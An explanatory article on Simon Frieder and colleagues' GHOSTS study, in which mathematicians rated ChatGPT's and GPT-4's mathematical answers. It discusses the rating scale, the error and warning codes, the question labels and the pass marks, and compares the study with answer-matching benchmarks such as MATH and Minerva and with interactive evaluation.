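# Simon Frieder's method for having mathematicians evaluate the mathematical output of language models

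## Why mathematicians rated the answers

Expert rating is a way to evaluate the mathematical output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A rater with mathematical training reads a model's whole answer, including the reasoning, and scores it. Simon Frieder, then a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Oxford, designed an early and unusually large evaluation of this kind and carried it out with seven co-authors. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,636 ratings of answers from two versions of ChatGPT and from its successor, GPT-4. The questions came from GHOSTS, a collection of 709 questions that the team assembled for this evaluation. They fall into six groups and range from school algebra to graduate textbooks and olympiad problems.

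Frieder has degrees in pure mathematics and computer science, and had worked on combining mathematics with AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. His articles on Oxford's news pages carry the name Frieder Simon. In one of them, *Mathematical capabilities of ChatGPT*, he looks back on the chatbot's first anniversary and says that going from the first idea to a finished preprint in January 2023 took three weeks, during which he also had to find the team and share out the rating. The GPT-4 ratings came later because OpenAI did not release that model until March.

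Frieder and his co-authors wanted to find out whether ChatGPT could help working mathematicians. Most of the evidence at the time came from anecdotes on social media. For instance, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had tweeted that he gave ChatGPT a sketch of a proof and let it fill in the details, and that the result "wasn't bad". The team built their questions around tasks like this, such as supplying a missing step, proving a textbook exercise, or naming an object from its description. Frieder mentions two further aims that did not depend on the current models, which he expected to be replaced soon. He wanted to outline a better benchmark for mathematics and to show how a dataset could measure more than difficulty.

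### Scoring by the final answer

Most mathematical benchmarks of the time needed no human reader because they relied on answer matching, in which software compares a model's final answer with a stored correct one and ignores the reasoning. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, a set of 12,500 problems from high school competitions, each with a single answer that fits in a few characters. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones, and the scoring program checks only whether the final answer is 7. Models learn to put the final answer inside a box command so that the program can find it. The program then applies a list of rules to accept equivalent answers, such as 0.5 for 1/2 or the factors of a polynomial in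 a different order.

Automatic scoring costs almost nothing once the model has produced its output, so a research group can test many models on thousands of problems. Scoring the same outputs again gives the same result, and there is no rater whose strictness or tiredness could affect it. A little human judgement is still involved in some cases. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark that draws on newly released competitions, used manual inspection whenever its scoring program and a language model acting as a second judge disagreed. This is much less work than reading every solution.

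### What the final answer leaves out

Most GHOSTS questions have no short final answer to check. One textbook exercise gives two sets A and B with certain properties and asks for a proof that A + B (the set of all sums of a member of A and a member of B) is closed, which means roughly that it contains its own boundary. ChatGPT's answer concludes that A + B is closed, but a bad proof would end with the same statement as a good one. The argument takes a point y outside A + B and in the next sentence writes y as the sum of a point of A and a point of B, which puts y inside A + B. Frieder and colleagues list this among the three worst of ChatGPT's textbook answers.

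In the conference version of *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*, Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues give reasons why using software to compare a whole proof with a stored one would reveal little about whether it is correct. The same theorem can have many proofs (they cite a collection of 122 for the Pythagorean theorem), the steps of a single proof can often come in a different order, and a model might produce a proof that nobody has written down before. A human has to judge a new proof like this because there is no stored version to compare it with.

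Overlap with a stored proof can still be useful. Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *NaturalProver* that one measure of it had a correlation of 0.93 with human judgements of whether proofs were correct. They calculated this from only four set-ups of one underlying model, and gave no guarantee about the finer aspects of the reasoning. Such a measure may help to rank systems, but it does not show whether a particular proof is correct.

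A second complaint is that a right-or-wrong mark conveys too little, even where there is a short answer to match. Simon, in *ChatGPT*, another article for the Oxford pages, grants that such a mark is sufficient for everyday mathematical reasoning but thinks it too coarse for advanced work. The MATH questions that the team included in GHOSTS show that it can be too coarse for less advanced work as well. The 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 29 per cent of them perfectly, but that figure alone does not show what went wrong in the rest. The raters found that the model's reasoning was often correct and that it tended to slip in routine operations, such as inverting a fraction or changing a sign; they recorded wrong computations 62 times. The difference matters in practice because a calculator can fix bad arithmetic but not bad logic. Simon notes that OpenAI was already connecting ChatGPT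 to the calculation service Wolfram Alpha.

Frieder and his co-authors did not always keep the two kinds of score separate. They compared the 29 per cent with the 50 per cent that Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, had achieved on MATH. Minerva's figure counts correct final answers, while a perfect rating requires the entire answer to be correct, so some of the gap may come from the stricter test.

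The last step in the argument is that a right answer can rest on bad reasoning. Simon's own example is not strong. He asked for the integral of 1/(2 + ln(3/2)), a trick question because the expression is a constant. ChatGPT replied that the integral had no elementary form. GPT-4 got it right, though with what Simon calls "slightly dubious reasoning". But the steps he quotes (call the denominator k, observe that k is constant, integrate 1/k to get x/k + C) are only long-winded. An appendix to the 2023 paper contains a much better example.

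### Two perpendicular lines

The question comes from MATH, but the authors turned it into a proof with a hole in it. They kept the beginning and the end of the stored solution, deleted the middle, and asked ChatGPT to fill in the missing steps. There are two lines in space,

(2, −1, 3) + t(k, 2, 1) and (2, −1, 1) + u(2, 1, 2),

where t and u run through the real numbers. The lines are perpendicular, the first one passes through the point (4, a, b), and the task is to find a + b + k. The solution that ChatGPT received names the two direction vectors, breaks off, and resumes with t = −1, a = −3, b = 2 and the final answer, −3.

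The missing part is short. Perpendicular lines have direction vectors whose dot product is zero, so 2k + 2 + 2 = 0 and k = −2. The first coordinate of the point (4, a, b) then gives 2 − 2t = 4, so t = −1. The supplied ending is then a = −1 − 2 = −3, b = 3 − 1 = 2, and a + b + k = −3 + 2 − 2 = −3.

ChatGPT instead set the two lines equal to each other to find where they cross, and gave the solution t = −1, u = −3. These values do not satisfy its own equations. They give −3 on one side and −4 on the other in the second coordinate, and 2 and −5 in the third. The lines cross only if k = 4, but they are perpendicular only if k = −2, so the point ChatGPT was looking for does not exist, and nothing in the question suggests that it should. ChatGPT then wrote the supposed crossing point as (2, −1, 3) − (k, 2, 1), restated a = −3 and b = 2, and repeated the boxed −3. It never gave a value for k, which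 is needed to work out the sum, and never used the fact that the lines are perpendicular. A charitable reader could extract k = −2 from its last equation, but only because the question had supplied t = −1.

Answer matching would mark this answer as correct, since the box contains −3. Frieder and colleagues list it among the three worst in its group. The other two end in wrong results, so answer matching would have marked them as wrong. One of them finds no multiples of 12 below 100, although the question gave the number as 8.

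The example is limited evidence because the question gives away the final answer, which no sensible designer of an answer-matching test would allow. It shows that a correct final answer can accompany a worthless argument, but not how often this happens. The frequency cannot be calculated from the GHOSTS ratings either, because they do not separately record whether each final answer was correct.

*MathArena* restated the case two years later, when MATH had largely stopped being a useful test of new models. It objects to final-answer benchmarks because a model may reach the right answer "through pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration". The best model averaged 87.6 per cent on four competitions that ask only for final answers, but no model reached 25 per cent on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for proofs and which expert human graders marked for the study. Newer models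 have long since surpassed those scores, and the comparison is imperfect because the olympiad problems are also harder. Even so, the proof scores could not have been predicted from the final-answer scores. *MathArena* criticises GHOSTS for covering only old models and for not having been updated since 2023, but does not object to its use of human raters.

### An earlier scheme for reading proofs

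Welleck and colleagues had people evaluate machine-written proofs before Frieder's team did. They trained versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on ProofWiki, an online collection in which each proof links to the theorems and definitions it uses. The main versions were given the titles of suitable theorems and definitions to use in each proof. Fifteen mathematics students marked whether each step was correct, whether it would be a useful hint, and which of 16 kinds of error it contained. They then scored each whole proof from 0 to 5, separately for correctness and usefulness.

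Four of the scheme's 16 kinds of error concern references. A step may misapply a definition (for example, by writing an even number as 2k + 1), cite a theorem that does not support it, cite one that does not exist, or cite the theorem it is supposed to prove. Frieder and colleagues thought the scheme was too closely tied to building proofs from references. ChatGPT was a closed system with no list of references for raters to consult, and its answers were free prose that might contain a proof, an integral or a definition. They wanted error codes that would fit all of these.

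The two schemes differ less than Frieder and colleagues suggest. Twelve of the 16 error types in Welleck and colleagues' scheme are not specific to references, and both schemes have labels for a missing step and a circular argument. GHOSTS adds labels for faults such as an overlooked edge case or a solution that breaks the rules of a puzzle, and warning codes for faults that do not make the answer wrong. It also drops the separate mark for usefulness, which is odd in a study of whether ChatGPT could help. The students in Welleck and colleagues' evaluation judged 32 per cent of the best system's proofs correct and 45 per cent useful, since a flawed proof can still point towards the right theorem. A mathematician looking for an assistant would presumably care about the second number.

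### Why not crowd workers?

Researchers who need many human judgements often use crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where members of the public do small tasks for pay. Frieder and colleagues ruled this out because, they argued, writing the questions and judging the answers both took graduate-level mathematics, and in some cases doctoral-level. For example, the proof about A + B is fluent and uses the right vocabulary, so someone who does not follow the argument is unlikely to notice that it first places y outside the set and then inside it.

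In the conference version, Frieder and colleagues add that Hendrycks and colleagues had been unable to use Mechanical Turk even for MATH, whose problems are easier than much of GHOSTS. This is a loose precedent, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted people to take the test, and checking a solution usually takes less skill than finding one. Welleck and colleagues' raters, some of them undergraduates, were able to evaluate a model's proofs after half an hour of training. But those students saw a correct proof before the model's, could skip any theorem they did not understand, and worked on theorems that the researchers had picked because they themselves could sketch a proof from the title alone.

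The expertise a rater needs seems to depend partly on how much help comes with the question. For a small set of 14 questions, intended for quick checks of new models, Frieder and colleagues wrote full solutions and explanations so that people without mathematical training could rate the answers. They did not attempt this for the whole of GHOSTS, and a group of the authors rated all the answers themselves.

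## Choosing the questions and the raters

Frieder and his co-authors took most of the GHOSTS questions from textbooks, a question-and-answer website and existing datasets, and wrote the rest themselves. They sorted the questions with three sets of labels: M for mathematical difficulty, Q for the type of question, and D for reasons the question was unlikely to be in a model's training data.

The difficulty scale has four levels, in ascending order:

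- M1: elementary arithmetic, as in the easier MATH problems
- M2: symbolic problems, in practice integrals
- M3: undergraduate and graduate exercises from well-known textbooks, and questions from the website Mathematics Stack Exchange
- M4: problems in the style of mathematical olympiads

The five types of question ask a model to do different things:

- Q1: state or name a mathematical fact
- Q2: give an overview that cuts across a whole field
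- Q3: calculate something
- Q4: prove a theorem or solve a puzzle
- Q5: complete a proof that has a gap or breaks off early

The D labels matter because a model trained on a question may repeat the answer without working it out. D1 stands for an unusual encoding and applies to the integrals, such as that of 12 + 6 cosh x. These come from a public test set in Polish notation, which puts an operator before the things it acts on, so that x + 2 becomes + x 2. The team converted them to ordinary notation, so ChatGPT's training data probably didn't include the exact questions, although it must have included many like them. D3 stands for spoken dialogue and covers short questions that an examiner might ask in an oral exam but that are rare in textbooks.

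D2, that the solution is succinct, is a weaker reason. It applies to the olympiad problems, which come from Arthur Engel's book *Problem-Solving Strategies*. The book includes the solutions, so they could well have been in the training data. Frieder and colleagues argue only that the solutions are so terse that repeating one would not show understanding.

| Group | Questions | M | Q | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
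| Textbook exercises | 130 | M3 | Q4 | none |
| Proofs with holes | 162 | M1, M3 | Q1, Q2, Q5 | none |
| Olympiad problems | 101 | M4 | Q4 | D2 |
| Integrals | 100 | M2 | Q3 | D1 |
| MATH problems | 138 | M1, M2, M3 | Q3, Q4 | none |
| Definitions and named theorems | 78 | M3 | Q1, Q2, Q5 | D3 |

The three groups with no D label contain 430 of the 709 questions, including all the exercises from widely used textbooks. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) concede that many GHOSTS questions could be in the training data of newer models. They advise people who build datasets to keep some questions secret, since a model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them. The secret questions must match the public ones in field, difficulty and proof technique, which takes effort. Testing a commercial model also means sending the secret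 questions to the company, which may later train models on them.

### Sixty combinations

Covering every combination of labels would take 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 sets of questions. For example, elementary arithmetic in an unusual encoding would need a separate set for each of the five question types. Frieder and colleagues judged 60 sets too much manual work for a single research group, so they tried to cover each label individually instead.

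GHOSTS fills only five of the 60 combinations, even if a file with several labels counts towards every combination of them. Some of the gaps are harmless, as it is hard to imagine an olympiad problem that only asks for a definition. Others make the results harder to interpret. Every olympiad question asks for a proof or a puzzle solution, and every question in the integral group is a calculation, so a low score could come from the difficulty or the type of question.

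The labels are also coarse, because they apply to whole files rather than to individual questions. For instance, the problem about two perpendicular lines in space is in a file labeled M1, although it needs vectors and a dot product.

### Scores by mathematical field

The team also labelled each answer with one or more codes from the Mathematics Subject Classification (MSC), the standard list of mathematical fields. They hoped this would show mathematicians in which fields they could trust ChatGPT more. GHOSTS has 78 codes in all. When the codes are grouped by their first two digits, the most frequent groups are real functions (127 occurrences), general (110) and functional analysis (77). "General" probably ranks so high because the classification has no suitable codes for very easy mathematics.

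The codes describe ChatGPT's answer rather than the question because, as Frieder and colleagues explain, some questions, such as which theorem is the most important in all of mathematics, do not belong to any field (ChatGPT chose Pythagoras's theorem). But "distribution" means one thing in functional analysis and another in probability theory, and ChatGPT strongly favoured the second meaning even where the question intended the first. Raters who followed the rule strictly would count such a mistake against probability theory, although the question was about functional analysis.

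A more serious problem with comparing fields is that the exercises were not equally hard. Frieder and colleagues warn that, for this reason, their chart of average ratings by field does not show how complex the fields are. Probability, for instance, comes up both in a graduate textbook by Rick Durrett and in the competition problems from MATH, so its average depends on how many questions came from each source. This also limits the codes' usefulness for their original purpose, because a mathematician cannot tell from a high average whether ChatGPT is good at a field or was given easy questions in it.

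### Did the ratings follow difficulty?

Frieder and colleagues report that the ratings closely matched how mathematicians would rank the difficulty of the exercises. The 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT scored highest on 30 questions that describe a mathematical object and ask for its name, averaging 4.30 out of 5. It scored lowest on the olympiad problems, where 75 per cent of its ratings were 2, the rating for an answer that shows understanding of the question but is entirely wrong. It received a single 4 and no 5 on these problems. Its average over the whole of GHOSTS was 3.20.

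The ratings did not follow the M labels. The naming questions are labeled M3, one level above the integrals, yet ChatGPT averaged only 2.51 on the integrals. Frieder and colleagues describe the naming questions as the simplest mathematically, since they require no logical thinking. These questions seem to be labeled M3 because the objects come from university mathematics, which is a poor guide to how hard the objects are to name.

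ChatGPT's performance also varied widely within M3. Among the textbook exercises, it did best on the first chapter of James Munkres's *Topology*, which covers simple set theory and logic, and substantially worse on the other books.

### Abstraction and sophistication

In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder and colleagues offer a better way to describe difficulty, which distinguishes a problem's level of abstraction from the sophistication of its proof. Abstraction depends on how many layers of definitions a reader must understand. Basic properties of topological spaces need one layer, while objects in algebraic geometry need several. A sophisticated proof needs an ingenious idea, even if the problem's statement is elementary, as is typical of olympiad problems.

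Two GHOSTS questions illustrate the difference. One, an M3 exercise, is to prove that if two sets A and B in a vector space are balanced, then so is A + B. A set is balanced if, whenever it contains a point x, it also contains λx for every number λ with |λ| ≤ 1. The proof is almost immediate, though the exercise looks hard to someone who has not met the definition. A point of A + B has the form a + b, with a in A and b in B, and λ(a + b) = λa + λb, which is again a point of A plus a point of B. ChatGPT's proof was one of its three best textbook answers.

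In one M4 problem, a move on an 8 × 8 chessboard swaps the colours of all the squares in a row, a column or a 2 × 2 block, and the solver must decide whether a series of moves can leave exactly one black square. ChatGPT wrongly answered that it can. The problem is easy to understand, but solving it requires noticing that every move changes the number of black squares by an even number. A row or column with b black squares before a move has 8 − b afterwards, a change of 8 − 2b, and for a 2 × 2 block the change is 4 − 2b. The board starts with 32 black squares, so the number always stays even and can never be one.

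The second question is less abstract than the first but more sophisticated. A single scale that places M4 above M3 mixes abstraction with sophistication. The order is defensible as a ranking of how hard people find the problems, since olympiad problems can trouble even professional mathematicians. But a graduate student who wants help with abstract definitions learns little from a model's score at M4.

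The GPT-4 results fit the idea of two separate kinds of difficulty. With 3.5 as the pass mark, GPT-4 failed on only two of the 17 files: the second chapter of Walter Rudin's *Functional Analysis*, which is abstract, and the olympiad problems. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4 answered only ten questions from each file.

Frieder and colleagues recommend new datasets in functional analysis to test abstraction and in partial differential equations to test intricate calculations, as well as larger collections for advanced problem-solving. But they still place existing datasets on a single scale in their overview, which they describe as ordered by difficulty and which lists olympiad collections after those at graduate and research level.

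### The raters and the test conditions

The authors who did the rating had mathematical backgrounds ranging from a master's degree to a professorship, and the more senior ones received the harder questions. This uses scarce expertise sensibly, but it makes the scores harder to compare. If senior mathematicians are stricter or more lenient than junior ones, some of the difference in scores between hard and easy questions comes from the raters.

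The team started a new session for every question so that earlier questions could not influence the answer. ChatGPT had one attempt at each question, and the raters could not ask it to explain or correct its answer. Frieder and colleagues justify this by saying that users want to avoid a "long-winded dialogue" on the way to a solution.

Frieder and his colleagues tested whether rewording the prompts would improve ChatGPT's answers. For 24 of the olympiad problems, they added an instruction to proceed step by step or made the task more explicit with words such as "Prove that". The average rating rose only slightly. ChatGPT made fewer false statements and wrong computations but more logical errors.

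Asking each question only once also leaves some results open to chance, because a model may answer differently the next time. On the 170 questions the team used to compare all three models, the two January versions of ChatGPT received about the same number of 4s, but fewer than half of these were for the same questions. The update may have made ChatGPT better at some questions and worse at others, but a second attempt by the old version might have changed the ratings just as much.

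### One attempt or a conversation?

Mathematicians who use a chatbot can ask what a symbol means, point out a mistake or request an example. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that an evaluation should include such interactions, because mathematics is an interactive practice and some benefits of feedback only appear over several exchanges. Frieder is a co-author, so the paper is partly a reply to his own earlier design.

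On CheckMate, a platform built for the study, volunteers tried to prove undergraduate theorems with help from InstructGPT (an older OpenAI model), ChatGPT or GPT-4, without knowing which one they were using. The 54 theorems came from ProofWiki, nine from each of six topics. Participants could have up to 20 exchanges on a problem and then rated every response from 0 to 6, separately for correctness and helpfulness. They ranged from undergraduates to professors, and the study collected 25 entries with 261 exchanges.

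Ratings for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, so correct responses were usually helpful too. However, one GPT-4 response with critical errors got 2 for correctness and 4 for helpfulness because it contained the outline of a correct proof and a theorem the participant could use. Some long-winded responses were completely correct but not very helpful.

In more than 90 per cent of first messages, people asked for a definition, asked a general question, pasted in the whole problem, or asked for a single step. Most GHOSTS questions resemble the pasted-in problems, which were more common among people with little experience of AI. Requests for definitions were popular and got some of the most helpful responses, which supports including such questions in GHOSTS.

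Conversations also revealed a fault that cannot appear in a single attempt. Collins and colleagues describe "frustration cycles", in which a participant corrected the model, and it apologised but gave another answer that still lacked the correction.

A skilled questioner can also find out where a model gets stuck. William Hart, a number theorist, asked GPT-4 to show that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + ⋯))).

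Hart suggested that GPT-4 remove one square root at a time and look for a pattern in the values. Since 3² = 1 + 2 · 4, the next root must equal 4, and since 4² = 1 + 3 · 5, the one after that must equal 5. GPT-4 readily followed the suggestion but made algebraic and numerical errors every time. Hart concluded that school algebra was often a bigger obstacle for it than the depth of the mathematics. A low rating for one failed attempt would not have shown that GPT-4 still failed after a hint about strategy.

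However, the interactive design has a weakness in its choice of raters. Some participants who doubted that they could solve a problem themselves rated wrong responses as completely correct. Those who could already solve it had to imagine what help they would want if they could not. So the people who most need an assistant are often the least able to check its answers, whereas GHOSTS relied on experts to judge correctness. Collins and colleagues suggest also sending the conversations to outside evaluators. In the journal version, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) also call for more problems per topic, to show differences between branches of mathematics more clearly.

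Conversations are also harder to compare. In GHOSTS every model gets the same question, but in a conversation the second message depends on the first response and on the skill of the person writing it. Collins and colleagues recommend using both kinds of evaluation. In December 2024, however, Frieder and colleagues wrote that almost all datasets gave a model one prompt with no further information, and named the CheckMate study as the exception.

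## Scoring an answer and naming its errors

Each rater gave an answer one rating from 1 to 5 and then added codes to explain it. Frieder and colleagues illustrate the ratings with questions about prime divisors. The prime divisors of 111 are 3 and 37. A model that answers "8 and 6" has understood the question but is entirely wrong, so it gets a 2. The answer "3 and 6" is half right and gets a 3. For 222, whose prime divisors are 2, 3 and 37, the answer "3 and 37" gets a 4.

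| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The answer misses the question |
| 2 | It addresses the question but is entirely wrong |
| 3 | It is partially correct |
| 4 | It is mostly correct |
| 5 | It is completely correct |
| e1 | Missing information or examples, or an ignored part of the question |
| e2 | A few wrong or vague statements |
| e3 | Many wrong or very vague statements |
| e4 | Wrong computation |
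| e5_1 | Claim that the proof requires an unrelated statement |
| e5_2 | Missing proof step |
| e5_3 | Overlooked edge case |
| e5_4 | Unsupported inference |
| e5_5 | Circular argument |
| e6 | Breach of the problem's rules, or the wrong sense of an ambiguous term |
| w1 | Silence about essential related information |
| w2 | Rambling: far more detail than the user wanted |
| w3 | Hallucination: unrelated information |
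| w4 | Odd behaviour, such as a strange proof structure or opinionated remarks |
| w5 | Unrequested change of notation |

The five parts of e5 all concern faulty logic, and raters had to choose one because a plain e5 would be uninformative. Most of the error codes name a kind of mistake, but e2 and e3 differ only in how much is wrong. The scheme uses "hallucination" (w3) for material that may be true but has nothing to do with the question. People now mostly use the word for invented facts, which would be e2 or e3 in this scheme.

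An answer rated 2, 3 or 4 must have at least one error code, and an answer rated 5 must have none. Error codes are optional for an answer rated 1, since analysing an answer to a different question is usually of little use. Warning codes can accompany any rating. For example, a model might correctly evaluate the integral of exp(−x²) over the whole real line but not mention that this is the famous Gaussian integral. That answer could get a 5 with the warning w1.

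Frieder and colleagues compare the codes to the messages of a compiler, the software that translates a program into a form a computer can run. A compiler reports an error when it cannot translate the program and a warning when the program is sloppy but usable. The usual roles are reversed here, as Frieder also points out in *DPhil the Future*, because the software writes and a human issues the errors and warnings.

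The comparison explains why an answer can have several codes and why a perfect one can still have warnings. A compiler usually reports the line where it found the problem, but these codes apply to the whole answer. A rater who wanted to show where a mistake was had to write a comment. The students who rated proofs for Welleck and colleagues marked errors step by step, which makes the errors easier to find.

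### The sum of two compact sets

Frieder and colleagues print one record in full as an example. The question, from Rudin's *Functional Analysis*, asks for a proof that if A and B are compact, then so is A + B. In the plane, a set is compact if it is closed and bounded. The theorem has a short proof. The pairs (a, b), with a in A and b in B, form a compact set, and addition is a continuous function that maps this set onto A + B. Continuous functions map compact sets to compact sets, so A + B is compact.

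The 30 January version of ChatGPT replied that the theorem was false and gave a supposed counterexample in the plane:

A = [−1, 1] × {0} and B = {0} × [−1, 1].

These are a horizontal and a vertical line segment that cross at the origin. ChatGPT correctly computed their sum, the filled square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], but then described the square as not compact. The square is compact because it is bounded and contains its boundary, so the supposed counterexample is consistent with the theorem.

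The rater gave this answer a 2, with the codes e3, e5_2 and e5_4 and no warnings, and commented that A + B is compact. The record does not link the codes to particular sentences, but e5_4 presumably refers to the step from the square to "not compact", and e5_2 to the lack of an argument for that step. The e3 is harder to justify, because the answer makes only two false claims, that the theorem fails and that the square is not compact, and the first rests on the second. The code e2 would fit the number of false claims better, though e3 reflects how much damage the mistake did.

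All three codes come from a single mistake about the square, so the number of codes does not reliably show how many mistakes an answer contains.

### A right conclusion from a false claim

The second example is a proof that ChatGPT had to finish. T is a linear operator on an inner product space, which is a vector space with a notion of length and angle, and the goal is to show that

|det T| = det √(T\*T),

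where T\* is the adjoint of T. The question supplies the decomposition T = S√(T\*T), in which S is an isometry, an operator that preserves lengths. ChatGPT took determinants of both sides, which gives det T = det S · det √(T\*T). It then stated that det S = ±1 and concluded that |det T| = |det √(T\*T)|. This is correct, and all that remains is to remove the absolute value on the right.

ChatGPT removed the absolute value around det √(T\*T) "since the determinant of a matrix is always non-negative". This is false, since a matrix with 1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has determinant −1. If the claim were true, the theorem would not need an absolute value on the left either. The correct reason is that the eigenvalues of √(T\*T) are all non-negative, and the determinant is their product. ChatGPT also makes a smaller mistake about det S, which over the complex numbers can be any number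 of absolute value 1, such as i. This doesn't affect the proof, which only uses the absolute value of det S.

Frieder and colleagues list the answer among the three worst in a set of 60 incomplete proofs. The other two reach wrong results, and one gives the sum of a series as 2 when it is 1/2.

The appendix shows neither the rating nor the codes for the determinant proof, so those given here are the writer's own. The false statements fit e2, and the inference from the general claim about determinants fits e5_4. A rater could add e5_2, because the argument about eigenvalues is missing. A rating of 4 seems fair, since replacing one clause repairs the proof. A stricter rater might give a 3, because the question left only two facts to establish and ChatGPT got one of them for the wrong reason.

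A similar answer appears among the three *best* on the olympiad problems. The numbers 1 to n stand in some order, each step swaps two neighbours, and the task is to prove that an odd number of steps never restores the original order. The standard proof counts the pairs that are out of order. Every swap changes this count by one, so the count alternates between even and odd. ChatGPT had the right idea but wrote that a swap leaves the parity unchanged, then concluded that an odd number of swaps makes the parity odd. It also assumed that the numbers start in increasing order.

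The codes e2 and e5_4 would also fit this answer. There is no contradiction, because each list ranks answers only within its own group, and the olympiad group was by far the weakest. But a reader who saw only the codes could not tell which answer the authors had put among the best and which among the worst.

### What counts as a pass?

Frieder and colleagues set the pass mark at 3.5, which is halfway between 2, the lowest rating for an answer that shows at least an understanding of the question, and 5, the highest rating. They give this reasoning in the caption of their chart. Elsewhere they describe 3.5 as the average of the lowest and highest ratings, but those are 1 and 5, which average 3.

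Whether ChatGPT passes overall depends on whether counting starts from 1 or 2. The table converts the average ratings into percentages of the available points both ways, in that order.

| Model | Average rating | Points, counting from 1 | Points, counting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 9 January | 3.20 | 55% | 40% |
| ChatGPT, 30 January | 3.29 | 57% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 79% | 72% |

Counting from 2 is reasonable, since an entirely wrong answer should not earn points for being on topic. However, the averages include answers rated 1, which then score below zero. Treating each 1 as a 2 before averaging would be more consistent and would raise the scores slightly.

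Some results do not depend on the choice of pass mark. The 9 January version fails on the integrals either way, with an average of 2.51, and passes on naming mathematical objects, with 4.30. GPT-4 averaged exactly 3.50 on ten integral questions, so a single rating one point lower would have turned its bare pass into a fail. With a pass mark of 3, it would have passed comfortably.

The pass mark also supports the paper's best-known conclusion, that a student would do better to copy from an average peer than to use ChatGPT in a university mathematics exam. Both versions of ChatGPT scored below the pass mark of 3.5 on most groups of questions. But no students answered the questions, so the paper doesn't show how an average peer would have scored.

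Another weakness of averages is that they treat the steps between ratings as equal. A model that always gets a 3 has the same average as one that gets a 5 half the time and a 1 the other half, although a mathematician would use them very differently. The share of perfect answers avoids this problem and needs no pass mark. It was 25 per cent for the 9 January version across all of GHOSTS. On the 170 questions that all three models answered, GPT-4 had almost twice as many 5s as the ChatGPT versions and about half as many 1s and 2s.

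This comparison on shared questions is also safer than comparing 3.20 with 4.15, because GPT-4 answered only miniGHOSTS. That set takes ten questions from every file regardless of size, so Olympiad problems and integrals, on which ChatGPT did badly, make up only 12 per cent of it, compared with 28 per cent of GHOSTS. Frieder and colleagues chose each file's ten questions so that the 30 January version's average on them was about the same as on the full file, but this does not correct for the different mix of files.

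### Patterns in the codes

On the MATH questions, the most common error code for the 9 January version was e4, for a wrong computation, which raters assigned 62 times. Frieder and colleagues give its frequency as 36 per cent. This must be a share of the error codes, because 62 of the 138 answers would be 45 per cent. About 98 answers were imperfect, so if raters used e4 at most once per answer, almost two thirds of the imperfect answers contained a wrong computation. The problems often require several operations in a row, and one mistake is enough to rule out a score of 5.

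The olympiad questions produced eight e6 codes, more than any other group of questions, because ChatGPT struggled with unusual constraints. When the raters asked which results are needed to prove a well-known theorem, ChatGPT sometimes gave a circular answer, listing results that follow from the theorem (e5_5).

The codes also show changes that largely cancel out in the average. When the team told ChatGPT to work step by step or reworded the task, errors shifted from e2, e3 and e4 to the e5 codes, possibly because an answer with more explicit steps has more inferences that can fail. This is only a guess, because there were so few questions and more than one kind of rewording.

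GPT-4 received many more w2 warnings for rambling than ChatGPT did, although its average rating was higher. It always added context, whether or not the question asked for it. Frieder and colleagues found that this often helped and raised the ratings, but sometimes made answers harder to read. They also note that the right amount of detail depends on the reader's background. A remark on why a theorem is important may help a student but annoy a specialist, so whether an answer gets a w2 warning depends partly on what the rater already knew.

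Raters recorded how confident a model sounded, as high, medium or low, separately from the rating and the codes. In the record for the compact sets, the confidence is "high". ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost never expressed doubt, even when they were completely wrong.

### The comparison with Minerva

Minerva's score of 50 per cent on MATH is based only on final answers, whereas ChatGPT's 29 per cent also takes the reasoning into account. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) obtained Minerva's exact score of 50.3 per cent by generating 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common final answer. The same model scored 33.6 per cent with a single solution per problem, which is how Frieder's team tested ChatGPT. Minerva was also given four worked examples before each problem, while ChatGPT was given only the question.

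Lewkowycz and colleagues also provide a rough way to adjust scores for faulty reasoning. They read a smaller Minerva model's solutions to 100 MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level, and estimated that 8 per cent of its correct final answers came with wrong or incomplete reasoning. At the hardest level, the estimate was 30 per cent. If the 8 per cent rate also applied to the largest model, its single-attempt score would fall from 33.6 to about 31 per cent.

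That is close to ChatGPT's 29 per cent, and the difference is well within the margin of error, which is about eight percentage points either way for a sample of 138 questions. Even the adjusted figures are not fully comparable, because GHOSTS took its questions from only some of the subjects in MATH. The evidence does not show that Minerva was much better than ChatGPT at writing correct solutions to these problems.

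GPT-4 scored 5 on 70 per cent of the 40 MATH questions in miniGHOSTS, beating Minerva's 50.3 per cent even though it was graded more strictly and had only one attempt.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also classified mistakes, but gave each wrong solution only one label. They looked at 201 problems that a small Minerva model got wrong and a larger one got right. The small model's main mistake was incorrect reasoning in 82 cases and incorrect calculation in 70. Single labels are easy to add up, but when a solution has both faults the rater has to choose one, whereas a rater in GHOSTS could record both.

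### Deriving the rating from the codes

In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder and colleagues suggest that raters could assign only error and warning codes instead of numbers. A rule would then turn the codes into a rating, and an answer with no error codes would get a perfect score. The authors present this as a middle ground between a single number and detailed feedback, on which raters may disagree. A practical advantage is that two raters who found the same errors would give the same rating.

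The 2023 codes would need changes before this could work. Under the old rules, an answer that misunderstands the question can get a score of 1 without any error code, so the new rule would give it a perfect score. A compulsory code for this error would easily fix the problem.

The middle ratings are harder to separate. For instance, error code e1 applies to a model that gives only 3 as a prime divisor of 111 and to one that gives 3 and 37 for 222. Each answer omits one prime, but the first lists only half of the prime divisors, while the second is good enough for a 4.

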